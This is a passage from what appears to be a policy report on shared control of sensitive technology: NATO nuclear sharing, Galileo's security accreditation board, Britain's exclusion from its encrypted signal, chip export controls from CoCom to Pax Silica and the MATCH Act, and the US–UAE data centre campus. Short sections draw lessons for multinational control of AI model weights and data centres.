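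Britain, which has its own nuclear submarines, also announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft to join the American sharing mission. A year later the Financial Times reported that Washington was discussing placing nuclear bombs in more countries, perhaps including Poland and the Baltic states, though a source told the paper that no agreement was imminent (Höller 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*). Other officials denied that such talks were taking place and described recent changes, such as the Finnish parliament's vote of 125 to 61 to lift a ban on nuclear weapons, as preparation for moving weapons in a crisis (Investor.bg, *НАТО ще модернизира ядрените си способности и ще подобрява планирането*).

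Alberque also thinks new storage sites are unlikely, because each new host would need one agreement that goes before the US Congress and another on storing the bombs. He instead expects NATO to certify more allied F-35As to carry the bombs, which requires neither agreement. If every ally certified all the F-35As it has or plans to buy, the number available for the mission would roughly triple. Each additional air force would give the United States another possible substitute if a host refused to fly, so wider participation could weaken the hosts' current vetoes.

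### What carries over to AI

A permissive action link keeps a bomb locked until a code is entered, which suits a weapon that is used only once. A model in service answers requests continuously, so its weights have to stay readable to the chips. A government that had agreed to unlock them would have no later chance to refuse. A lock for a running model would have to close unless its holders kept renewing their permission. Splitting the keys to the weights among several states would therefore not be enough without a shared means of stopping the model, such as a kill switch. Stopping the model could also do harm, since hospitals might by then depend on it, whereas withholding a bomb's code leaves everything as it was.

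The comparison works better for weights in storage or on their way to a partner, because an encrypted file is useless without the key. Starting a large training run or handing over the weights is also a single act, and requiring a key from each of two states could let either one veto it. But the keys would no longer protect the weights once one partner could read and copy them.

The ability to copy a model also weakens a host state's veto. A state could shut down the data centre on its territory, much as Germany could ground its Tornados, but the developer could keep running the same model in another country. The Multilateral Force had the same flaw, because a say over its weapons would not have restrained the United States, which had others.

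Shared decisions should be easier for AI in one respect, because the release of a new model can usually wait weeks. NATO's main argument against vetoes is that a nuclear decision may have to be made in minutes. With weeks available, several governments could realistically be asked to consent, and consulting them could still change the outcome. Defence against a fast cyberattack might need an exception like the one in Canada's 1965 procedures, and the partners would have to define the emergency narrowly.

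The failures of 1959 and 1960 are the most useful part of this history for AI because they had little to do with the bombs themselves. Both governments had accepted rules on custody, but units under pressure to be ready ignored them until visitors from Congress inspected the bases. A data centre's staff would be under similar pressure every day to keep a service running, and leaving both keys with one engineer would save them time. Partners that divide custody of a model would need inspectors who can enter the site unannounced and do not answer to its operator.

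## Galileo's separate board for security approval

One agency runs the satellites of Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, but a board of member states that does not answer to that agency decides whether they are secure enough to launch and use. Like the American GPS, Galileo broadcasts precisely timed signals from which a receiver calculates its position. It opened to the public in 2016 and now serves more than five billion smartphone users, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026). The system is under civil control, but armed forces can also use it.

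Galileo's most sensitive part is the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted signal for government-authorised users such as police forces. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum on European Union Legislation* (2015) compares it to GPS's military signal. At that time, British officials expected all of Galileo to be fully operational in 2020, but PRS was still approaching its initial operating stage in July 2026, according to Mitchell's *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (2026).

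### Who holds which power

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/696* (2021) is the binding law and sets aside about €9 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system from 2021 to 2027. The Union owns whatever it pays for in full, apart from PRS receivers that contain classified technology. The European Commission, the Union's executive, has overall responsibility and sets the general security requirements. The European Space Agency (ESA), a separate organisation, designs and develops the system and buys the launches. The European Union Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA), based in Prague, operates it. The Union's ownership is more useful than Euratom's title to nuclear fuel because the Union's own agency operates the system.

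Member states protect the ground stations on their territory and decide who may use the Public Regulated Service (PRS). They also make up the Security Accreditation Board, which authorises launches and the operation of satellites and ground stations. The board must also give its approval before anyone connects Galileo to another system, and before a company develops or makes PRS receivers.

Each member state has one representative and one vote on the Board. The Commission and the High Representative, who is the Union's foreign policy chief, have seats but no votes. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by qualified majority, which normally means at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. When the Board discusses classified PRS matters, only states with a national PRS authority take part.

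A single government therefore cannot block an approval, although it could on Urenco's committee. This matters because a satellite stays out of service until the Board authorises it.

### How the Board stays independent

The Board sits inside the agency whose work it approves, so the Union's lawmakers took several steps to keep the two separate. Neither the Commission nor the agency's managers may direct the Board's decisions. Its voting members elect the chair from among themselves. Agency staff who work for the Board cannot hold other jobs in the agency, and the chair, not the executive director, recruits, assesses and disciplines them. The Board also writes its own part of the agency's work programme, which the agency must include unchanged.

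EUSPA's *Rules of Procedure of the European Union Space Programme Security Accreditation Board* (2025) also require members and observers to declare any relevant jobs held in the past five years, as well as outside funding, current investments and the interests of close relatives. Anyone with a conflict must stay out of the discussion and the vote.

The separation has weak points. The agency's executive director drafts the budget that funds the Board, though the Board's chair helps and can attach a statement. If someone interferes with the Board and the agency can't put it right, the Commission investigates and chooses the remedy, even though it is also responsible for delivering the programme. The Board must also consider the cost and delay of any security measure, and its timetable must not hold up the agency's. These rules are sensible for a public service, but they also give managers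 ways to press for quick approval.

The Board is independent of Galileo's managers but not of governments. The agency's main governing board also has a representative from every member state, and a government whose companies build satellites might want its representative on either board to be lenient. In 2026 the European Commission proposed a separate founding law for the agency that would mostly repeat the current rules.

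### From launch to service

The Board must be satisfied with the security of the satellites and of the sites that will control them before any launch, such as the joint launch of SAT 33 and SAT 34 on 17 December 2025. National authorities accredit the sites on their own territory and report to the Board, which bases its decision on theirs. The agency, as operator, analyses the threats and sets the operating procedures. A panel working for the Board then does its own reviews and tests and reports on the risks.

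The Board's inspectors can visit sites and see any information related to security, and member states must not discriminate between inspectors from different Union countries. But the host's national authorities must agree to the visits and supervise them. An inspector who could arrive unannounced would be more likely to catch the sort of lapse that congressional visitors found at NATO's nuclear bases.

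The control centre in Germany took about a week to get the new satellites working and pointed at the Earth. Early in 2026 the satellites sent their first navigation signals to a test station in Belgium for tests that ESA had designed. Engineers checked the atomic clocks and security functions while operators moved the satellites into their final orbits, 23,222 km up.

Each satellite then needed the Board's permission to enter service. The Board's secretariat normally sends out an agenda twenty days before a meeting and the supporting documents a week before. The members can hold the discussion in three stages. First, everyone concerned, including ESA and the agency's operators if the Board has invited them, goes over the facts. The states then try to agree among themselves, and finally everyone returns to discuss the decision before the Board takes it. This lets the operator explain itself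 without being in the room while the states deliberate. The chair signs the decision and addresses it to the Commission. For routine matters, the chair can instead circulate a proposal, which passes if no state objects in writing by a deadline. If a state objects, the proposal goes back for consultation and perhaps a vote.

The Board authorised SAT 33 in May 2026 and SAT 34 on 23 July, seven months after the launch.

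### National control of the encrypted signal

Each member state decides for itself whether to use the Public Regulated Service (PRS), who in the country may use it and for what, including military purposes. These rights come from the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011). A state that uses PRS must set up a national authority, which sorts users into groups and manages their access. The authority obtains the keys to the encrypted signal from the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre, which the EU Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) operates, and distributes them to users. It also monitors the security of their receivers.

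A state can organise this as it likes, within common minimum standards. While still an EU member, Britain made it illegal to use, make or export PRS technology without a licence. The UK Space Agency's *Guidance for applicants* explains how to apply for one. Luxembourg was still drafting the rules for its authority in 2023 (Luxembourg government, 2023).

The other members may never learn how a state uses the service. GOVSATCOM, a sister system for secure satellite communications, began operating in January 2026. Cyprus was the first country to use it, at the request of its armed forces. "How Cyprus has used it, we don't know," the agency's director said in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus first EU state to use new secure satellite communications system* (2026), calling this a matter of national sovereignty.

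Control over the equipment is tighter. A company that wants to make PRS receivers, or the security modules inside them, needs the Board's authorisation. The authorisation must be reviewed at least every five years, and the Board can revoke it if the company breaks the rules. Exports outside the Union may go only to countries that have an agreement on PRS or host part of the system's ground equipment.

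The Union has little power over a national authority that falls below the standards. The Commission can audit it and recommend changes. If the authority has neither complied nor agreed on an alternative within three months, the Commission informs the Parliament and the Council and proposes measures. It cannot cut the country off, because every member state has a right to uninterrupted access.

### The Council's emergency power

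A navigation signal can be dangerous even when it is working correctly, for example if an enemy uses it to guide missiles. The Council of the European Union, in which the member states' governments meet, can then tell the agency what to do. Under its *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/698* (2021), anyone in the system who detects a threat informs the High Representative, who proposes instructions and assesses their effects. The Council must approve the instructions unanimously.

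An attack may leave only a few hours to respond, so the High Representative can issue provisional instructions alone. The Council must confirm, change or cancel them as soon as possible, and they expire after four weeks in any case. The governments can also prepare instructions in advance, and officials rehearse the procedure every year.

The default is therefore to keep the service running. One official can restrict the signal for up to four weeks, but a longer restriction needs every government's support. This suits a system that aircraft and ambulances depend on, but it would work badly if the threat came from a member state, because that state would have a vote on the response.

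### Britain's exclusion

British companies and engineers had already done much of the work on Galileo when Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. The UK government's *Technical Note*, published in May 2018, lists the satellites' payloads, the ground control system and the PRS software among British contributions. Britain also hosted sensor stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island, and a backup site for the security centre.

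The dispute began before Britain left the European Union. In January 2018 the Commission's top official wrote that allowing Britain into discussions about Galileo's later development "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. The Commission kept British officials out of security discussions about the system after 2019, and British firms could no longer bid for secure contracts. Companies with existing contracts had to plan how to deliver the work from inside the Union after Britain left.

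Britain objected that the Union was deciding their future relationship before negotiating it. The two sides had agreed in December 2017 that British firms could keep taking part in Union programmes for the rest of the budget period. Britain argued that it had left its past spending on Galileo out of the financial settlement only because it expected to keep full access. It warned that excluding its industry could delay the programme by up to three years and cost up to €1 billion more. PRS is years late, but that alone does not show that the exclusion delayed it.

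Britain asked for only some of its old rights back. It offered to pay its share, keep hosting the ground stations and follow the same security rules as members. In return it wanted uninterrupted access to PRS, a chance for its companies to compete for secret work, and the right to make security modules. It also asked to attend the Security Accreditation Board, because it would not trust the signal for defence unless it could check the system's integrity itself.

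Michel Barnier, the Union's chief negotiator, replied that Britain had chosen to leave and that the rules had long been in place. Banks (2018), in *Barnier*, quotes him as saying that the Union had a responsibility to maintain its autonomy and protect its essential security interests. European Interest reports that when asked whether Britain could help develop the signal, he called the restriction "a unanimous decision of the 28", meaning that Britain itself had agreed to it. According to CER's *A hitchhiker's guide to Galileo and Brexit* (2018), the Commission also feared that relying on a non-member would undermine the Union's ability to act alone in defence. British officials suspected that the other members wanted the contracts for their own industries.

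The Union had the better legal argument about security modules. Under its 2011 decision, outsiders could use PRS and make receivers if they signed agreements on secrecy and access, but those agreements could not cover the modules. Britain had a stronger case about the Board, where Norway, which is also outside the Union, now takes part without a vote. Britain's complaint about timing was also fair, though the Union had a real difficulty, because a British firm that won a secret contract in 2018 would still know the secrets after Britain left.

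On 30 November 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, announced that Britain would stop seeking access to Galileo's secure parts, according to the industry group ADS. Britain's cyber security agency and defence ministry had concluded that using the encrypted signal (PRS) would not be in the country's security interests unless Britain was fully involved in developing it. The Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018) reports that the government would keep working with the United States on military GPS and explore building its own system. The government dropped plans for that system in 2020. The University of Leicester's *UK–EU Space Cooperation for European Strategic Autonomy* recommends that Britain negotiate to rejoin Galileo, including PRS, and accept the EU's security rules and pay its share of the costs.

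### Approval and departure in an AI partnership

States that shared a data centre could set up a similar board to approve the site before anyone switched on the chips. Galileo's Board decides whether to connect the system to others, and an AI board would need the same power over each link to another member's data centre. Galileo's Board may hold as few as three ordinary meetings a year, which is reasonable for satellites that stay in orbit for years, but a data centre's operators change its software constantly. An AI board would need permanent staff who could approve routine changes quickly, or the operators would start making them without asking.

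Leaving each state to decide how it uses the system would be riskier with AI. Galileo's members can tolerate not knowing what Cyprus does with a communications link, but they might not accept the same uncertainty about a model that one member could use to break into another's power grid. Partners sharing an AI system would probably need to agree on some forbidden uses and on a way to detect them.

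When Britain left the EU, Galileo could cut off its access to the Public Regulated Service (PRS), because users depend on keys from a central body, which can stop issuing them. An AI partnership could cut off a departing member in the same way only if it had offered hosted access to its models without giving members the weights.

Britain's refusal to be only a customer suggests that states may not keep partners by offering access alone. A government that relied on another country's model for defence would want to know how the developers had trained and tested it, and whether anyone had hidden a flaw in it. If its partners withheld that information, it might reject the model, as Britain rejected PRS. Partners would do better to agree, before anyone wants to leave, on what a departing member may still see, which contracts it can finish and what it gets back for its contributions. Britain and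 the Union had to argue about all of this while they were also negotiating the rest of Britain's departure.

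## Control of chips by supplier states, from CoCom to Pax Silica

Making an advanced AI chip requires firms in at least five places, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each government can stop part of the supply by refusing an export licence. These governments act under separate laws and no joint body can overrule them, whereas Galileo's members decide on security through one board. The United States and its allies have tried several times to coordinate these powers, from CoCom, a Cold War committee, to Pax Silica, a political coalition launched in December 2025.

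### Who can stop an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. ASML also makes most deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, and its main rival in these is Japan's Nikon. Other Japanese firms, such as Tokyo Electron, make equipment that coats and etches the silicon. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory.

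If a country's firms are the only source of something essential, its government can hold up production alone. Cutting off a buyer is harder when firms in several countries make the same thing, because the buyer can go to any country that still allows the sale. The Netherlands can keep EUV machines from China by itself, but blocking DUV machines requires both the Netherlands and Japan, and blocking many etching tools requires both the United States and Japan. If the United States acts alone on those etching tools, American firms lose the orders and China can buy from Japan instead.

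### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, worked in secret and was not based on a treaty, but it lasted more than forty years and grew to seventeen members, including Japan. Members agreed by consensus on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Each government then applied the lists through its own law and issued its own licences.

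For the most sensitive goods, a government that wanted to allow a sale had to ask the committee for an exception, and a single objection could block it. This suited the United States, usually the strictest member. The United States also claimed powers outside the committee, and in June 1982 it forbade European companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies in fulfilling the contracts, and President Reagan dropped the ban that November.

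The most famous breach of CoCom's controls involved companies in Japan and Norway. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. Both companies gave their governments false descriptions of the equipment, so neither sale came before CoCom. In 1985 an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied the report, and the ministry took no further action until American officials pressed it with their own evidence.

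A Japanese court later fined the company and gave two of its employees suspended sentences. The US Congress imposed heavier penalties in 1988, when it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred Toshiba Machine's parent company from most US government contracts. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still disputed, because its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

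CoCom had no inspectors, so the other members depended on the exporting state to investigate its own companies, much as Urenco's members had in the Khan affair. CoCom also could not punish anyone, so the most serious penalty came from the United States, which had the largest market. American officials still rely on that market to enforce export rules abroad.

### Wassenaar and the loss of the veto

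CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. The members still agree by consensus on lists of arms and of goods with both civil and military uses. But each government licenses its own exports, and no other member can veto them. A government that approves a sale another member recently refused must report it.

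Wassenaar members must therefore still agree unanimously on what goes on the control lists, but they no longer decide jointly on exports as CoCom members did. This combination works poorly for a fast-moving technology, because a new kind of machine stays off the lists until every member agrees to add it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics have accused Russia of blocking updates. A government can still control exports of the machine under its own law, but if it does so alone, its companies may lose sales to foreign rivals. Controls on chipmaking equipment have therefore grown out of agreements among the few countries that make it.

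### How three governments aligned their controls

The first such control applied to a single Dutch EUV machine, which a Chinese customer was due to receive during President Trump's first term. The machine contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a pro-Trump newsletter, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed and the machine was never shipped. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China ever since.

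In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese competitors of American toolmakers could still sell there, so American officials pressed both governments to follow. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding early in 2023. That July, Japan began to require export licences for 23 more kinds of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands began to require them for the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines.

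The United States could also restrict sales by foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's territory, but this rule can cover goods that have never been in the United States. The Department of Commerce can require a licence for an item made abroad if the item, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is a direct product of specified American technology or software. A separate rule covers foreign goods with more than a set share of American parts. Foreign companies have reason to comply because they could otherwise lose access to American components, software and customers. The first Trump administration applied the foreign direct product rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Commerce extended it to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands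 and Japan.

In practice, allies could keep the power to license exports by adopting rules that the United States found acceptable. In 2023 the US government began licensing exports of two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch government updated its rules in September 2024 and took over the licensing. From April 2025 it also required licences for certain measuring and inspection equipment, a change that Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* describes as closely aligned with American policy. The Dutch have had less freedom in controlling these exports than their legal authority suggests.

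### The dispute over older machines

These controls did not cover most DUV machines, and Chinese chipmakers bought them in large numbers. They now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023, according to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese engineers can use these machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 by exposing the silicon several times. Only about 40% of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%.

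American legislators want to close this gap with the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026. It would give allies a deadline to match American restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. If an ally missed the deadline, the Department of Commerce would have to extend American controls to that ally's machines. The Senate version allows 150 days, plus one possible delay of up to 90, and the House version allows 240. The House version would also forbid officials from using their power to delay the controls as a way to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice.

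As of early December 2026 the bill was not yet law but had become likely to pass. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the drafters had replaced earlier versions' ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement that companies get American permission.

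The Dutch government rejects the bill because it would override Dutch licensing decisions. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, referring to the town where ASML is based. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said publicly that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them. He privately urged ministers to keep their criticism quiet to avoid a reaction in Washington, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek business newspaper relaying Politico. Pete Ricketts, one of the bill's main sponsors in the Senate, told Politico he would not accept milder terms to protect European industry. Japanese companies had the impression after their own talks in Congress that the sponsors might drop some of the broader provisions.

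### The Pax Silica declaration

While this dispute was growing, the State Department was building a much broader coalition. On 12 December 2025 the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and "frontier foundation models". The signatories intend to screen foreign investment more carefully, rely less on unreliable suppliers and give trusted partners access to advanced technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, wording that leaves each government in charge of its own export rules.

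The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), said two days after the signing. When Lithuania was considering whether to join in August 2026, its foreign ministry told the cabinet that the declaration was not a treaty and would create no rights or obligations under international or national law. The declaration has no common list of goods, no voting rule and no penalties, so it is a weaker instrument of control than CoCom or even Wassenaar, and only each country's export law binds companies.

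Governments chose Pax Silica's members largely for what they could contribute, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. For example, Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. The Emirates also host data centres whose American chips come with conditions. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by its second summit in June 2026, according to the Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*. The newest included the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, and countries with a smaller role in the chip industry, such as Argentina and Kazakhstan. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, which favours growth over strict regulation. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

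The Dutch signature on 24 June was valuable to the coalition because of ASML. Sjoerdsma said that membership would strengthen his country's trading position. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reports that he had spent the previous day in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act. The two positions were consistent, since the declaration asked the Netherlands only to cooperate, while under the bill the US would tell it what to prohibit. The EU's signature adds little to export control because member states, not the Commission, issue the licences.

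### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today reprinted the declaration with the State Department's introduction.

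The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout to mean AI in general, although researchers usually use the term for a future AI far more capable than people. Trump had ordered the US government to adopt the term in September 2026, and a footnote explains that for some participants it refers to artificial intelligence. The signatories were therefore agreeing about the supply chains of existing technology, and the text contains no forecast about machines that surpass humans.

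Its main contribution is a definition of sensitive technologies. These include goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that are essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. A technology is sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories, or if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to their security. It also defines critical infrastructure, which includes ports, power supplies, communications networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

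These definitions are wide enough to include model weights as well as chips and chipmaking machines, but they do not settle particular cases. Two governments could apply the San Francisco definition to the same DUV machine and reach opposite conclusions. CoCom, by contrast, had lists that a customs officer could check a machine against. The declaration also does not name the hostile actors, and Israeli and Emirati officials might disagree about which countries they are.

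The signatories resolved to set up working groups to put their common purpose into practice, and the State Department proposed five. They would cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security and resilience of AI. Export licences do not appear in any of the titles. The last group seems the most natural place to work out a common list, if the governments want one.

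The ten signatories do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica without signing, as Canada was doing in June. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security* relays a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco text the following week. By early December there was no public confirmation that any of them had signed.

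### What the coalition has achieved so far

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a shared asset of humanity and objecting to exclusive groupings, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report quoted in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

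Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, argues that opponents are already using AI supply chains for political coercion. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends it as the group best placed to advance American leadership in technology. He also thinks its loose structure lets the United States make a different bargain with each partner. But he concedes that it had produced few tangible results by the summer of 2026. Those he discusses include a training programme with Stanford University and a scheme to speed up trusted cargo. He says a proposed investment fund involving companies from Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates still needs some early successes.

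The largest industrial project is still unsettled. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April and offered about 1,600 hectares for a technology hub north of Manila. Students, Indigenous groups and environmental campaigners have protested, saying the hub could threaten ancestral land and draw the country into the rivalry between the United States and China. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replied in November that there was no deal yet to object to, according to the Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). He wants the Philippines to help decide the direction of AI rather than be only a customer.

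### Who pays for the controls

A common export policy costs some members far more than others. China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and 19% in the first nine months of 2026. ASML's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. Tokyo Electron and America's Applied Materials depend on China for an even larger share of their revenue. The United Kingdom and Australia sell few chipmaking machines, so they could support a strict policy at little cost. Neither Pax Silica text provides for sharing the losses.

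China can also make complying harder. In 2026 it adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by following American law. China could also restrict exports of raw materials that chipmakers need.

Opponents of the MATCH Act add that lost sales would weaken the companies whose research keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A ban could also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances scarcer, because China uses DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's supply of one common type. John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, expects that even without a ban, China will use imported machines to build its own industry and push ASML out.

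China's poor chip yields suggest that denying it EUV machines has worked, which supports further denial. But they also suggest that existing controls already constrain China heavily, so extending them to older DUV machines may bring only a modest benefit. Ending maintenance may matter more than blocking new sales. Two large Chinese memory makers have reportedly stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. Critics reply that ending maintenance would encourage Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and learn to maintain or copy them.

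### Goods that pass through third countries

A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs regular visits from its maker's engineers, so it is hard to move unnoticed. AI chips are small and valuable, and a buyer in a country with weak enforcement can resell them. A licensing government sees the first buyer's paperwork, but it needs help from other governments to learn where the chips went next. Unlike Toshiba Machine, which hid a machine's capabilities from its own government, a chip smuggler usually hides the final customer.

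To track exported chips, the United States is relying more on its own laws than on the coalition. The Chip Security Act, now set to be included with the MATCH Act in the defence bill, would direct the Department of Commerce to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other firms had said such tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Shortly before the bill advanced, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for American government audits.

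Pax Silica's own contribution is Pax Pass, a system that checks cargo, assesses its risk and clears trusted shipments quickly through customs, beginning in Panama. The United States has committed $50 million to it, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Bean suggests that Pax Pass's tracking data could also help enforce export controls. Customs services would then need to share what they find, because smugglers are unlikely to join a voluntary inspection scheme.

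### When the United States changes its policy

Partners also have to plan for quick changes in American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into three tiers. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates resented being placed in the second. The Trump administration abandoned the system within months, and all three countries are now in Pax Silica. Trump also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies.

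The sharpest complaint is that the United States treats chips and machines differently. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, while Congress was preparing to stop ASML from selling older equipment. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, and another bill in the defence package would block sales of its next generation of chips to China for at least 18 months. But the Dutch had reason to wonder whether they were giving up revenue for common security or to strengthen the United States' bargaining position.

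The newsletter Amuse on X defends this flexibility, arguing that a president can offer allies and rivals better terms if Congress has not fixed the outcome in advance. It cites the Dutch decisions of 2019 and 2024 as successes for negotiation. This is a reasonable argument against the MATCH Act, but it does little to reassure an ally that has already restricted its companies and then sees the president relax American rules in a separate deal with China.

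European governments are also unsure whom to negotiate with. According to an official quoted by Politico, when they complained to the White House about the bill, it replied that the bill was Congress's idea and the administration had not wanted it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but Congress may have settled the text by then.

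CoCom gave its smaller members some protection against such reversals, because the United States, like them, needed the committee's consent to sell the most sensitive listed goods to the Soviet bloc. Pax Silica gives its members no say over American sales to China. It also gave them no say when the United States cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the month of the coalition's summit.

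## Data centres in one state under another state's rules

A supplier state can enforce an export licence most easily before the chips leave. Once they are running abroad, the host state's police, courts and power company are much closer to them than the licensing officials are. The largest attempt to keep American rules in force inside another country's data centres is a campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. It is supposed to reach five gigawatts, which could equal a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

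### Who builds, runs and uses the Abu Dhabi campus

G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building the campus. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, and its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. In the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies will operate the data centres. The two governments reserved the computing power for big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and promised stricter checks on customers' identities. The announcement did not name the land's owner. The first large part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

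The governments published no percentages for sharing the capacity. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The first approval for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025 the United States let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Microsoft, which has its own data centres in the UAE, said that month that it had licences for GB300s equal in computing power to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

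In July 2026 the United States largely switched from counting chips to listing approved recipients. The binding text is the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed, no end date |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
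| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed, no end date |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed |

The rule does not limit quantity, but every final user of a shipment must be on the list. The Emirati investment fund MGX is not on the list but can expect officials to look favourably on its licence applications. The rule is oddly strict towards G42, whose approval expires after 270 days even though the company has accepted years of American scrutiny. The Emirati armed forces, by contrast, have an approval with no end date.

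### The security conditions

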